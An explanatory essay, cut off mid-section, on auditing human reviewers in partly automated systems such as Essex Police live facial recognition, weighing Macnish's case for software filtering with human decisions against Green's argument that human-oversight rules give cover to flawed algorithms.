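# Auditing human judgement in partly automated surveillance and decision systems

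## Partly automated systems, the people in them, and what an audit is

Police forces, welfare agencies and employers use partly automated systems, in which software sorts through more faces, claims or applications than staff could examine, and a person decides what happens to the cases it picks out. This person, the reviewer, may be a camera operator, a police officer or a caseworker. Organisations often defend these systems by saying that the reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. An audit of human judgement tries to establish whether the reviewer does catch them, and who is responsible for the result when the reviewer does not.

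### One alert, from camera to street

Essex Police, in the east of England, uses live facial recognition, which matches faces as people pass a camera. Cameras on a marked van film a stretch of street. Software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to photographs on a watchlist of people the force wants to find. When a score reaches a chosen threshold, the software raises an alert. It discards all other faces.

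Under the Essex Police (2026) operating procedure, an operator then compares the two pictures by eye and notifies an officer on the street only if the match looks correct. The officer approaches the person, checks their identity from documents or with a fingerprint device, and then decides whether to arrest them, deal with the matter in some other way or let them go. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and the officer makes the final decision even when the operator favours one. An alert on its own should not ordinarily justify an arrest either. All of this has to happen before the person has walked too far from the camera.

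So two people review the same recommendation, meaning any output the reviewer has to act on, whether an alert, a score, a candidate match or a proposed decision. Their roles overlap. The force's separate policy document (Essex Police, 2026) assigns the formal "adjudication" of an alert to the officer, with the operator helping as needed, but under the procedure the operator has already discarded the alerts that looked wrong. Anyone tracing a mistaken stop would need to find out which of the two actually judged the match, and whether either assumed that the other had.

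### Who filters and who decides

Manual, partly automated and fully automated systems differ in who filters the cases and who decides about those that remain. In a manual system people do both. Essex Police gives the example of an officer searching the crowd on a busy high street for faces from a dossier of 1,000 photographs. In a partly automated system the software filters, scores or recommends, and a person decides before the result takes effect. In a fully automated system no person needs to decide, as when a phone unlocks after matching its owner's face. *Snapshot paper facial recognition technology*, published on the British government's website, notes that facial recognition can be partly or fully automated.

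The label "partly automated" fits some of the people in a system better than others. A human operator looks only at passers-by who trigger an alert. For everyone else the process is fully automated, and the operator has no chance to notice a wanted person the software has missed.

Benefit checks have the same structure. Software scores claims for the risk of fraud or error, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate, ask for documents or stop a payment. In hiring, software ranks applicants and a recruiter chooses whom to interview, often without opening the lowest-ranked applications. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database for matches to a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera. British police forces can run such searches on the Police National Database, which they use to share intelligence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) is about the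 database's face-matching software. A search run without a threshold returns its nearest matches whether or not the person sought is in the database, so the investigator has to recognise when none of them is right. If the investigator fails to do so, police can arrest the wrong person. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective search confused him with someone else.

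### Where people judge

Checking a match is only one of the human judgements in such a system, and earlier decisions limit what the check can achieve. In Essex a senior officer, normally a superintendent, authorises each deployment, approves the criteria for the watchlist and sets the minimum threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer passers-by who merely resemble someone on the list, but it also misses more people who are on it. Tests can measure both effects, but how many innocent people it is worth troubling to find one more wanted person is a human judgement.

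Essex Police's decision to keep its facial recognition threshold at 55 shows how much discretion remains after testing. The force commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge, paused its deployments when the results raised concerns about bias, and then received a further evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, while the laboratory judged 55 equitable. *Live Facial Recognition* (Essex Police, 2026) reports that the force turned to Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against going above 55, and against going below 50 without exceptional need. Taylor thought 51 was possible, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

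A threshold also affects who bears the errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) put the false alert rate for Black women at about 1 in 375 with a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000 images, roughly five times the rate for all volunteers. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting. It found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55, but the test produced only seven false alerts there, too few to reveal a difference.

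People also choose the images. Essex Police traced three false alerts that came within a short period to poor photographs that staff had loaded onto the watchlist. The force then changed the settings so that the software rejects faces below a minimum size. The operators who saw those alerts were dealing with a mistake made before the deployment began. In a retrospective search, the result also depends on which frame the investigator submits.

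After the review, someone has to act on it, and someone may later have to hear a complaint or an appeal. Even with a good match, the officer still has to establish who the person is and whether there are grounds for an arrest. Whoever hears an appeal has to reconstruct these steps from whatever evidence survives, and Essex Police deletes its camera footage within 31 days unless a legal duty or a complaint requires it to keep the material.

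When many people are involved, it can be hard to say who "the human in the loop" is. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) drew on interviews with German police investigators and data analysts, and preferred to speak of humans in the plural. Investigators were often unfamiliar with how the software worked, while analysts did not necessarily know enough about the case to understand what a result meant. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can interpret an output correctly and decide to disregard it. Brandner and Louban doubted that either group, as things stood, could fill that role alone.

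### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A false positive is a person the software wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. The mix of right and wrong alerts on an operator's screen depends on how often the software makes each error and, just as much, on the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, with a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 images, the software detected 89% of listed faces and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others, or 1 in 5,700. Suppose 100,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list. The software flags 0.89 × 10, or about 9, of the listed people and 0.00017 × 99,990, or about 17, of everyone else. About two in three of these 26 alerts are wrong. Who gets stopped then depends on the judgement of the operator and the officer who review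 the alerts. If they approve every alert, officers stop all 26 people, including the 17 who are not on the list. If they reject only the wrong alerts, officers stop only the nine listed people.

For this reason, Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, warned against judging police systems by the false positive rate alone and asked forces to also publish precision, the share of matches that are correct. In Radiya-Dixit's illustration, a system scanning a crowd of 10,000 produces ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is only 0.07%, but the precision is 30%. National guidance for British police suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 passers-by. In the earlier example, a system at that limit would produce about 100 wrong alerts and nine right ones.

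The test conditions matter a good deal. The laboratory ran the software on footage filmed in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras about ten times each. They had been told not to look down at their phones as they approached. With a watchlist of about 180,000 images, the software raised seven false alerts, all involving three of the volunteers. The laboratory then divided the false alert rate by ten to estimate the rate for 18,000 images, and by a hundred for 1,800. The estimate for 1,800 images is 1 in 57,000, which would mean about two wrong alerts in the example instead of 17.

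The detection rate is even less certain. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that in the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past cameras during a live deployment in Chelmsford, and the system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold of 55. False matches were also extremely rare in that study, although Wilding and Booth note that four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. The settings of the two tests may explain part of the gap in detection, since the rate ranged from 84% to 93% between filming days even within the laboratory's footage. The table combines each detection rate with the laboratory's estimates of false alerts, again for 100,000 passers-by of whom 10 are on the watchlist.

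| Images on watchlist | Listed faces detected | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 89% | 9 | 17 | about 2 in 3 |
| 18,000 | 50.7% | 5 | 17 | about 3 in 4 |
| 1,800 | 89% | 9 | 2 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1,800 | 50.7% | 5 | 2 | about 1 in 4 |

Essex Police's use is much closer to the lower half of the table. Its watchlists in 2026 have held roughly 1,900 to 2,600 images, and listed people seem to pass its cameras more often than in the example. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement that reported 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false matches over 22 deployments. At the laboratory's rate, that many faces would produce six to eight wrong alerts. The laboratory's estimate rests on three volunteers and could easily be off by that much, and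 the force had since tightened its image standards. But 30 of the alerts led to no intervention, and Radiya-Dixit points out that a match nobody checks in person may be an undiscovered misidentification.

An operator who sees almost nothing but correct alerts faces a different problem from one who has to reject two in three, because long runs of correct output encourage trust. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation because a machine made it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It threatens human review as a safeguard, because a reviewer who defers to the software will approve its false positives and will not look for its false negatives. Experiments differ on how strong the tendency is and when it appears.

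### What an audit is and who carries it out

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone other than the decision-maker. Unlike a general review, it requires the auditor to state in advance what would count as a failure. Criteria for human judgement might include a legal requirement that the reviewer take a real part in the decision, a rule that the reviewer give a written reason for every override (a decision that departs from the system's recommendation), or a maximum error rate.

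Several kinds of auditor do this work, with different powers. Internal auditors belong to the organisation but not to the team that makes the decisions, and they can usually see the most. Regulators check compliance with the law they enforce. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, audited Essex Police with the force's consent (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026). By August 2026 it had made 107 recommendations on facial recognition to five forces (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Inspectorates examine how well a police force or public service does its job. Public audit offices report to parliaments on how public bodies spend their money and what they get for it, and may also examine an algorithm that selects benefit claims. Outside researchers have the least access but the most freedom to choose their criteria. Radiya-Dixit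 designed an audit for people independent of the police, with ethical as well as legal standards, and found that none of three British deployments had ensured a reliable human in the loop.

An audit of human judgement can assess accountability or reliability. Accountability concerns whether an identifiable person or body had the authority to decide, can give reasons and has to answer for the outcome. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, a reviewer reaches the right decision. A system can easily have one without the other. An operator may sign every decision, explain it in full and still be wrong half the time. Reviewers may also be right nearly always in a unit where no one can later establish who made a particular decision.

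Accountability and reliability also need different evidence. Written authorities, training records, decision logs and interviews are relevant to accountability. Reliability can only be measured against ground truth, the correct answer to a case, established independently of both the software and the reviewer. The ICO's (2025) audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces found that trained staff oversaw the matches, and gave a high level of assurance about the forces' procedures. The ICO said its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information, and do not assess the technology in detail. The National Physical Laboratory tested the technology but not the operator's review. A force could therefore do well in both assessments and still not know how often its operators approve a wrong match.

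Essex Police's policy distinguishes the false alert rate before an operator reviews the alerts from the rate afterwards. The difference should show how many wrong alerts the operator removed, but the policy counts every alert the operator dismisses as false, so a correct match that the operator dismisses is recorded as the software's error. The force also sends volunteers whose pictures are on a special watchlist past the cameras. This can show how many listed people the software misses, but because the alerts it produces are correct, it can't show whether an operator would reject an alert for a stranger who looks like someone on the list.

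### Five views of the reviewer

What an auditor should look for depends on what the human reviewer is meant to contribute, and there are five main views about that. The first, defended by the philosopher Kevin Macnish, is that software should filter and a person should decide, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Critics of human review answer that reviewers mostly approve what the software presents, which lends legitimacy to decisions that are effectively automated. Others would restrict human judgement wherever software predicts better, because they think overrides then add more errors than they remove. A fourth view is that review works if the reviewer has the time, information, training and authority to disagree. The fifth puts responsibility ahead of accuracy and holds that a person must be answerable for each decision, however well the software performs.

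## The case for letting software filter and a person decide

Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking Eyes*, argues that control rooms work badly when they rely entirely on people or entirely on software, and that a system in which software filters and a person decides also has faults, but fewer. He judges these systems by their efficacy, which he treats as a moral matter because surveillance that cannot achieve its purpose intrudes on people for nothing. His argument therefore depends on how well operators and software perform, and some of the evidence on that is now old.

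### Operators with too much to watch

In 2007, eight operators in Glasgow were responsible for 420 monitors. In 2011, a single employee in Worcester watched up to 100. Nothing of interest happens for most of a shift, and operators get bored. Even an attentive operator can miss an odd event while concentrating on another part of the same picture, or overlook a large change that happens during a blink or the sweep of a camera. No one can watch everything, so operators choose whom to watch, and Macnish thinks they often choose by stereotype.

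His main evidence comes from three British control rooms in 1995 and 1996. *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* (Norris and Armstrong, 1999) reports that a researcher shadowed 25 operators there for 592 hours and recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator watched someone for more than a minute or at the request of someone outside the room, such as a store detective. Men were the main target in 93% of cases, teenagers in 39% and black people in 31%. The researchers could find no obvious reason for the surveillance in 36% of cases. The share was 65% for teenagers but only 21% for people over 30, and 68% for black people but 35% for white people. On one occasion two operators followed a young black man to the clothes shop where he worked and trained a camera on the door, expecting him to run out with stolen goods.

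This surveillance led to little action. Norris (1997), in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, reports that police went to the scene 45 times and made arrests on 12 of those occasions.

The study is good evidence that operators chose people by age, sex and race, but weaker evidence that they chose badly, because arrests depended heavily on the police. Operators could not make an officer attend. Surveillance from the control room in a police station led to 32 deployments and nine arrests, while surveillance from a poorer district's own control room led to three deployments and no arrests. In 21 cases the tape probably held enough evidence to justify an arrest, but police made arrests in only 12. Norris and Armstrong point out that black people made up 32% of those watched but 9% of those arrested, and that teenagers made up 39% and 18%. These arrest percentages match a total of only 11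 people, two of them teenagers and one of them black. Nobody recorded what happened on the screens operators were not watching, so the number of offences they missed is unknown.

Macnish acknowledges much of this. The data were 15 years old when he wrote, covered 25 operators, and came from council-run cameras, which were a small part of the total. Operators may have become more professional since. He used the study because he knew of nothing better. Two of his figures need correcting. He writes that teenagers made up 65% of the people watched for no obvious reason, which seems to reverse the original finding; the study's other numbers put that share at about 56%. He also gives the arrest rate as 24% of deployments, but 12 arrests from 45 deployments is 27%.

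Whether his remedy works depends on who sets the software's criteria. In the poorer district, a police officer told the operators at the outset to give priority to black youths. Software that chose whom they watched would not have helped there if the same officer had set its criteria.

### Prejudice in the code

Some philosophers have hoped that machines would be fairer than people. Emrys Westacott pointed out that a speed camera, unlike a traffic officer, is unaffected by a driver's race, class or manner. Macnish accepts this for speeding, where the rule is simple, but not for behaviour that someone must first define as suspicious. Whoever writes the definition may be as prejudiced as any operator, and that prejudice then affects everyone the cameras cover instead of only the people one operator watches during a shift.

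Software can reproduce operators' bias without anyone intending it. Macnish imagines a city of 10,000 people with 5,000 shoplifters, including all 2,000 of its teenagers. If operators film mostly teenagers, developers who learn from that footage will build software that looks for teenage behaviour. The software could catch the 2,000 teenagers, who are 40% of the shoplifters, and miss the 3,000 adults. The arrests would then seem to confirm that shoplifters are young. In real cities most teenagers don't steal, so the same software would also lead to the harassment of innocent teenagers. Macnish therefore starts from a presumption against profiling by group. Profiling by behaviour can raise the same problem, because a behaviour such as wearing a hood or attending a place of worship on a certain day may identify a group.

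His most detailed example comes from SUBITO, a European Union project that funded his research and developed software to detect abandoned luggage. To tell an abandoned bag from one left with a friend, the software has to work out who is with whom, partly from how closely people walk together and how they avoid others. Studies have found that walking habits vary. People walk at an average of 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and Germans and Indians keep different amounts of space in a crowd. Software tuned to Western pedestrians might therefore fail to recognise a non-Western traveller's friend and treat a bag left with that friend as abandoned. Macnish presents this as a risk and reports no test in which it happened.

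He also thought software lacked common sense. A program that raises an alarm when someone bends beside a parked car will also flag a person tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit, unless a programmer has accounted for each of these. He noted one advantage of software, which is that developers can correct a bias everywhere at once, whereas a manager has to retrain prejudiced operators one by one.

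### Blinkered and unblinkered operators

In Macnish's account, partial automation leaves the constant watching to software and the interpretation of people's behaviour to the operator. Operators make fewer choices themselves, so they have fewer occasions to rely on stereotypes. They may also notice that the software keeps flagging the same kind of person. Macnish acknowledges that these benefits are not guaranteed. An operator who shares the software's bias will not notice it, and one with a different bias may dismiss a correct alert because the person does not look like a thief.

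The strength of this case depends a lot on what the operator can see. Macnish calls an operator "blinkered" if the system shows only what the software has flagged, and "unblinkered" if the operator receives alerts but can also look elsewhere. The operators of live facial recognition in Essex are blinkered, at least while they are looking at the alert screen.

Suppose the software flags 80% of the people it should, and the operator accepts 90% of those correct alerts. A blinkered operator, who can remove alerts but not add them, then finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the people sought, which is fewer than the software flagged. An unblinkered operator who also spots one in ten of the people the software missed finds another 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, for a total of 74%. The benefit of having an operator is fewer false positives. Macnish writes that partial automation may reduce false negatives in both designs,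 and this may be true compared with an operator working alone. Compared with software working alone, a blinkered operator can only increase false negatives, and an unblinkered one reduces them only by finding more of the people the software missed than he or she wrongly dismisses.

In 2012 Macnish preferred the unblinkered design for most purposes, because software could recognise so few behaviours that a blinkered operator would miss too much. He expected blinkered systems to become the better choice as software improved, but did not think blinkering would always be necessary. If equipment that scans luggage for explosives raises only a few false alarms a day, an operator can easily deal with them, and further filtering may be unnecessary.

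### Cheap errors, costly errors and SPOT

Some false positives do more harm than others. Macnish describes an airport where an operator notices someone, takes a longer look, and alerts staff on the ground, who watch the person and may then take them aside for an interview. Officers then arrest the person or let them go. Someone whom staff rule out before the interview is an intermediate false positive (Macnish's term is "non-final") and may never know they were under suspicion. The harm rises sharply once staff stop the person. A final false positive is an innocent person still under suspicion when the last stage ends. The harm to them depends on what follows. Macnish contrasts an operator whose approval sends an officer to ask questions with one whose approval fires a remote-controlled gun.

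Widening the filter can therefore make sense. If software looked for attackers by their walking pace, including slower walkers might catch an attacker with a limp, but it would also give the operator more false alerts to reject.

Macnish illustrates the stages with Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme run by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Officers picked people out without software. They watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a number of points. If a passenger's total passed a threshold, officers sent the passenger for extra screening. Passing a second threshold triggered a referral to the police. The figures below cover May 2004 to August 2008 and come from *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the US public audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

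| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Boarded at airports with SPOT | about 2 billion | |
| Sent for extra screening | 151,943 | less than 0.01% |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | about 9% |
| Arrested | 1,083 | about 8% |

Macnish uses the same totals but describes them a little differently. He says the TSA observed 2 billion people, although that is the number who boarded. He also says that officers interviewed 14,104 people, but GAO found that police did not always respond to a referral or choose to question the passenger. Macnish counts the 13,021 people referred but not arrested as final false positives. As in the control rooms, this treats police decisions as the correct answers.

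Whether SPOT failed depends on what it was for. The most common ground for arrest was immigration status (427 cases), followed by outstanding warrants (209) and fraudulent documents (166). TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases. At least 16 people whom prosecutors later connected to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. Macnish thinks critics were wrong to call SPOT a failure without asking about its purpose. If the programme was meant to find people about to attack an aircraft, it did not err by missing a terrorist who was flying to visit his mother and had no reason to look nervous. He thinks SPOT's real fault was that its stated purpose could mean finding either people about to attack or terrorists in general.

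GAO's more basic objection was that the TSA had introduced the programme nationwide without first validating its scientific basis, so no one knew whether it worked better than selecting passengers at random. TSA (2010) responded by citing over 1,800 arrests and a passenger with explosive components at Orlando in 2008, but arrests without a comparison group cannot show whether the programme did better than random selection. In a 2013 follow-up, GAO drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

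This is awkward for Macnish's division of labour, which leaves the person to read intentions. Operators may be good at seeing that someone is tying a shoelace, but seeing that someone is lying is much harder. Little evidence supports a system that relies on operators to detect lies.

### False alerts to keep operators awake

Partial automation also creates complacency, a form of automation bias. Macnish suggests that false alerts could help, because operators who know that 60% of flagged cases are wrong may be less inclined to rely on the software. The 60% is only an illustration, and he cites no experiment that tested the idea.

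These alerts are harmless only if the operator rejects them. If 60 out of 100 alerts are wrong, an operator who catches 95% of the errors lets three innocent people through to the next stage, while one who catches half lets through 30. The remedy is therefore safest with operators who already catch most errors, and they hardly need it. It might also teach operators to expect false alarms and dismiss correct ones. Still, if Macnish is right, operators tend to stop checking after a record like the one Essex Police's supplier reported, 173 alerts without a false match.

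### Privacy, distance and discretion

Macnish weighs privacy separately from efficacy. He imagines an operator, John, who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a lingerie shop. Had he been in the street, she could have noticed him and walked on. Software that looks for a particular behaviour will not single Jessica out for who she is, and a blinkered operator will see her only if something she does triggers an alert. An unblinkered operator has nearly as many opportunities to pry as one using a manual system. There is some evidence for the worry. Norris and Armstrong judged 10% of the targeted surveillance of women to be voyeuristic, and in nearly 600 hours they found only one case of an operator watching over a woman for her protection. Norris once suggested to Macnish that photographs of the operators should hang in the streets they watch.

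An operator watching the street from a distance is in no danger and so has time to think and ask advice, but cannot hear what people are saying or ask them a question, and may never meet anyone who would correct a prejudice. Automation increases this distance and reduces discretion. Macnish gives the example of a homeless person who might persuade a member of staff to let them into a cashless underground railway, but could not do so at an automatic barrier. Less discretion means fewer prejudiced decisions but also fewer sympathetic ones. He reasons that if these effects cancel out, privacy favours the blinkered design.

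He does not show that they cancel out, and the people who lose a sympathetic hearing may not be the ones less prejudice would protect. People also don't always use discretion kindly. Norris and Armstrong describe operators and police officers who gathered to watch a couple's row on a screen, cheering and booing, and nobody sent help when the man hit the woman.

Macnish raises other problems that he leaves open, including change of purpose. Software for finding abandoned luggage might also find lost children, or pick out members of a religious group. He asks whether a system installed to stop terrorists would be a success if all it did was reunite children with their parents. A similar question arose about SPOT. The Intercept (2015) quotes an aviation security official who said that anyone looking for people who met enough of the criteria was "just looking for illegal immigrants".

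Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, which *Surveillance Ethics* (Macnish, 2022) describes as the muting of legitimate democratic activity for fear of persecution. Automation may not reduce this effect, since a protester who sees a camera can't tell whether a person or a program is monitoring the footage.

### Scanning that no person sees

The privacy argument for automation assumes that scanning by a machine does not itself invade privacy. The American judge Richard Posner defended that assumption in a 2005 newspaper article, which TeachPrivacy quotes and criticises. Posner wrote that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not a sentient being, and that its sifting keeps most private data from human readers. A US appeals court reasoned similarly about software that scans e-mail for viruses or pornography. That decision was later vacated, and *Computer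 Processing and the Law* (2009) discusses it with some doubt. Posner did accept limits. In a passage quoted by Young (2006), he wrote that the surveillance statute would restrict an intelligence officer who wanted to examine a conversation the program had picked out.

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replies that automated analysis of personal data breaches privacy whether or not the machine understands the data. A machine that understands them breaches privacy as a person would, and one that does not needs a person to complete the analysis, which breaches privacy too. The second half of this argument proves less than Müller wants, because a person completes the analysis only for the cases the machine selects, and no one looks at a face that facial recognition discards as unmatched. But Müller adds that suspicion raised by a machine is not sufficient legal ground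 for a person to look. This disagreement with Posner has practical consequences, because if Müller is right, even an intermediate false positive who never learns of the alert has lost some privacy without good reason.

Other critics think it matters little whether a person or a program does the looking. Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, describes a credit card company's program that blocks a customer's purchases with no employee involved, and concludes that privacy law should cover programs because they can change a person's life. In a partly automated system, a person decides before anything like this happens, so the example applies more to full automation. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, also rejects the distinction between human and computer scrutiny as a test of whether someone's privacy has been invaded. Open Rights Group's *Automate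 and chill* points out that European data protection law does not make this distinction.

The distinction between software and people can also protect privacy. The law article *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* agrees with Posner that people legally lose no privacy when their information reaches only automated systems. It warns that American courts have begun to treat these systems like human beings, so people who use an online service are considered to have disclosed their information to someone and lose constitutional protection.

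The dispute is partly about what privacy is. On an "access" account, people lose privacy when someone actually obtains information about them, while on a "control" account they lose it as soon as they can no longer decide who may obtain it. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, favours the access account, which fits his earlier claim that automation protects Jessica. But if a system keeps information that no one has looked at, someone may look at it later. Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, cites an American intelligence rule under which electronic data count as "collected" only after they have been processed into intelligible form. He also cites the then Director of National Intelligence, who compared the National Security Agency's stored data to a library of mostly unread books. On either account of privacy, a system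 that deletes unmatched faces at once is much safer than one that keeps them.

### Training and common sense

Macnish's argument depends heavily on two premises. The first is that training and supervision can reduce complacency, for which he cites no trial. A later study of English operators, *CCTV operators' perspectives on protecting soft target terrorist locations in England*, recommends combining continuous training with more power for operators, who described themselves as marginalised. The second premise, that partial automation would remain preferable even if its flaws proved impossible to resolve, is too strong. If an operator looks only at what the software flags and approves every alert, the system makes the same errors as a fully automated one, with the added cost of the operator's salary.

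His other premise, that software lacks common sense, holds less well now than it did in 2012, when programmers had to specify the behaviours they wanted a system to recognise. Current video-understanding models learn from huge collections of images, video and text, and can describe a scene in ordinary language. Shown a man crouching beside a car, such a model can report that he is tying his shoe, even though nobody programmed a rule for that behaviour. Its accuracy with a distant, badly lit figure on a particular street camera would need to be tested on site. Macnish's later work does not address this change. Reviewing Macnish's 2018 textbook in *You Are Being Watched*, O'Hara (2018) found very little on machine learning.

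Human common sense was never a very high standard either. Norris and Armstrong describe an operator who zoomed in on a black man with dreadlocks crouching at a bicycle rack. The operator stopped suspecting him when he fitted a lamp to the bicycle and rode away. The operator had to keep watching to see this, and software can keep watching too.

Macnish's reasoning implies that better software should shift the preference towards blinkered operators, but there are reasons to hesitate. The fewer mistakes the software makes, the harder it is for operators to stay alert for them, so strengthening one premise weakens the other. The privacy advantage also shrinks if a model produces a searchable description of everyone who walks past, most of whom no operator would have noticed. A learned bias is also harder to correct, because there is no single line of code to change. And where operators see only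 alerts, nobody finds out what the software has missed. Showing them a small random sample of unflagged footage would help, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of the people in it.

A model that can describe a scene can also label someone in it as suspicious. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, argues that people keep meaningful control only if they restrict machines to outputs that are not value judgements. Software could then report that a bag has stood alone for five minutes, but a person would have to decide whether that was suspicious. His restriction rules out some of the filtering that Macnish allows, because by the time a blinkered operator sees a "suspicious" person, the software has already made the judgement that Robbins reserves for people.

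### What an auditor would examine

An auditor who shared Macnish's view would begin with the system's purpose, because nobody can count errors without knowing it. SPOT's 1,083 arrests are successes if the aim was to find offenders, but irrelevant if it was to stop attacks on aircraft. The auditor would compare the purpose that managers approved with the reasons for recent stops to see whether the purpose had changed. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance?*, adapts further questions from the just war tradition, including who authorised the surveillance, whether it was a last resort, whether it is proportionate, and whether it spares people who have given no cause for suspicion.

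The auditor would then count the people at every stage, from the first alert to the final outcome, and note how each stage burdens an innocent person. Breaking the figures down by age, sex and race could reveal bias in the filter or in the operator's choices. To see whether the filter is useful, the auditor would need to compare the people it flags with people selected at random, a comparison that GAO found missing from SPOT.

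Some of the remaining checks depend on whether the operators are blinkered. If they are unblinkered, records of where they pointed the cameras would show whom they watched without an alert, and for how long. If they are blinkered, the auditor would need to find out what happens to footage the software does not flag, and whether anyone ever looks at a sample of it. In both cases the auditor would want to know how often operators accept wrong alerts compared with right ones, because similar rates would mean that the operators add almost nothing. For the software, Robbins says outsiders need to know its training data, expected inputs, possible outputs, function and the limits within which it should operate.

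Macnish's central claim is that software and a human operator work better together than either does alone, but he did not measure their performance. An auditor could test the claim on footage for which investigators have established who should have been flagged, by comparing the results from the software alone, operators alone, and the two together. The claim holds for that system if the combination makes fewer serious errors than either does alone. If the software does just as well without the operator, the organisation needs a reason other than accuracy for keeping a person in the role.

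## The case that human review gives cover to automated decisions

An organisation may also keep a reviewer because the reviewer makes the software easier to defend. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight often have this effect. He thinks reviewers cannot do the checking these rules expect, so the rules make poor software look safe and front-line staff take the blame when it fails.

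### Three kinds of rule

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government software, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff are free to override the software. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, a legal test of whether a person took a real part in the decision.

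He thinks the restrictions on solely automated decisions protect very few people. In criminal justice and child welfare, where software has caused the most protest, an official usually makes the final decision, so the restrictions do not apply. Where they do apply, an agency can get round them by having someone approve each result. The law thus gives agencies a reason to introduce rubber-stamping (approving recommendations without examining them). Many of these laws also let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and many will not know they can ask. Tech Policy Press notes that European law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review.

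Letting reviewers override recommendations helps only if they can tell which ones are wrong. Green concludes from the research that they mostly cannot. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The documents that demand meaningful human involvement generally want reviewers who can disagree with the software, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green responds that most judges and caseworkers are already allowed to disagree with the software, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to check its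 predictions.

Checking a recommendation may be quite easy when reviewers can get information that the software lacks. A police officer who doubts a face match, for example, can ask the person for identification. But a judge who doubts a risk score can only compare it with another prediction, because nobody can know yet whether the defendant will commit a crime in the next two years.

### How oversight makes software acceptable

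Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew that critics had found errors and bias in such programs, but it let judges consider the scores at sentencing if they used their discretion and received a written list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

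Green calls this circular. If scores may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they may, the court's worries about errors remain. He overstates the contradiction a little, because a score could tip a close case without dictating the result. But the court had little basis for assuming judges could limit a score's influence in this way. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to put before a judge at all.

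Oversight also lets an agency both praise its software and excuse it. Austria's public employment service promoted a program for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When people objected, the service described the program as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use software known to be less accurate on Black faces in a largely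 Black city.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, since a retrospective search can return mostly wrong candidates even when it works as intended. Correct identification therefore depended almost entirely on the investigator's check, and Green objects that agencies rely on such checks without evidence that they work.

He also argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify some systems. If police use of facial recognition is unjust in itself, better review only makes it harder to oppose. This argument rests on a moral judgement about surveillance. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for the police to use facial recognition can reject the argument and still accept his criticism of untested review.

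### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

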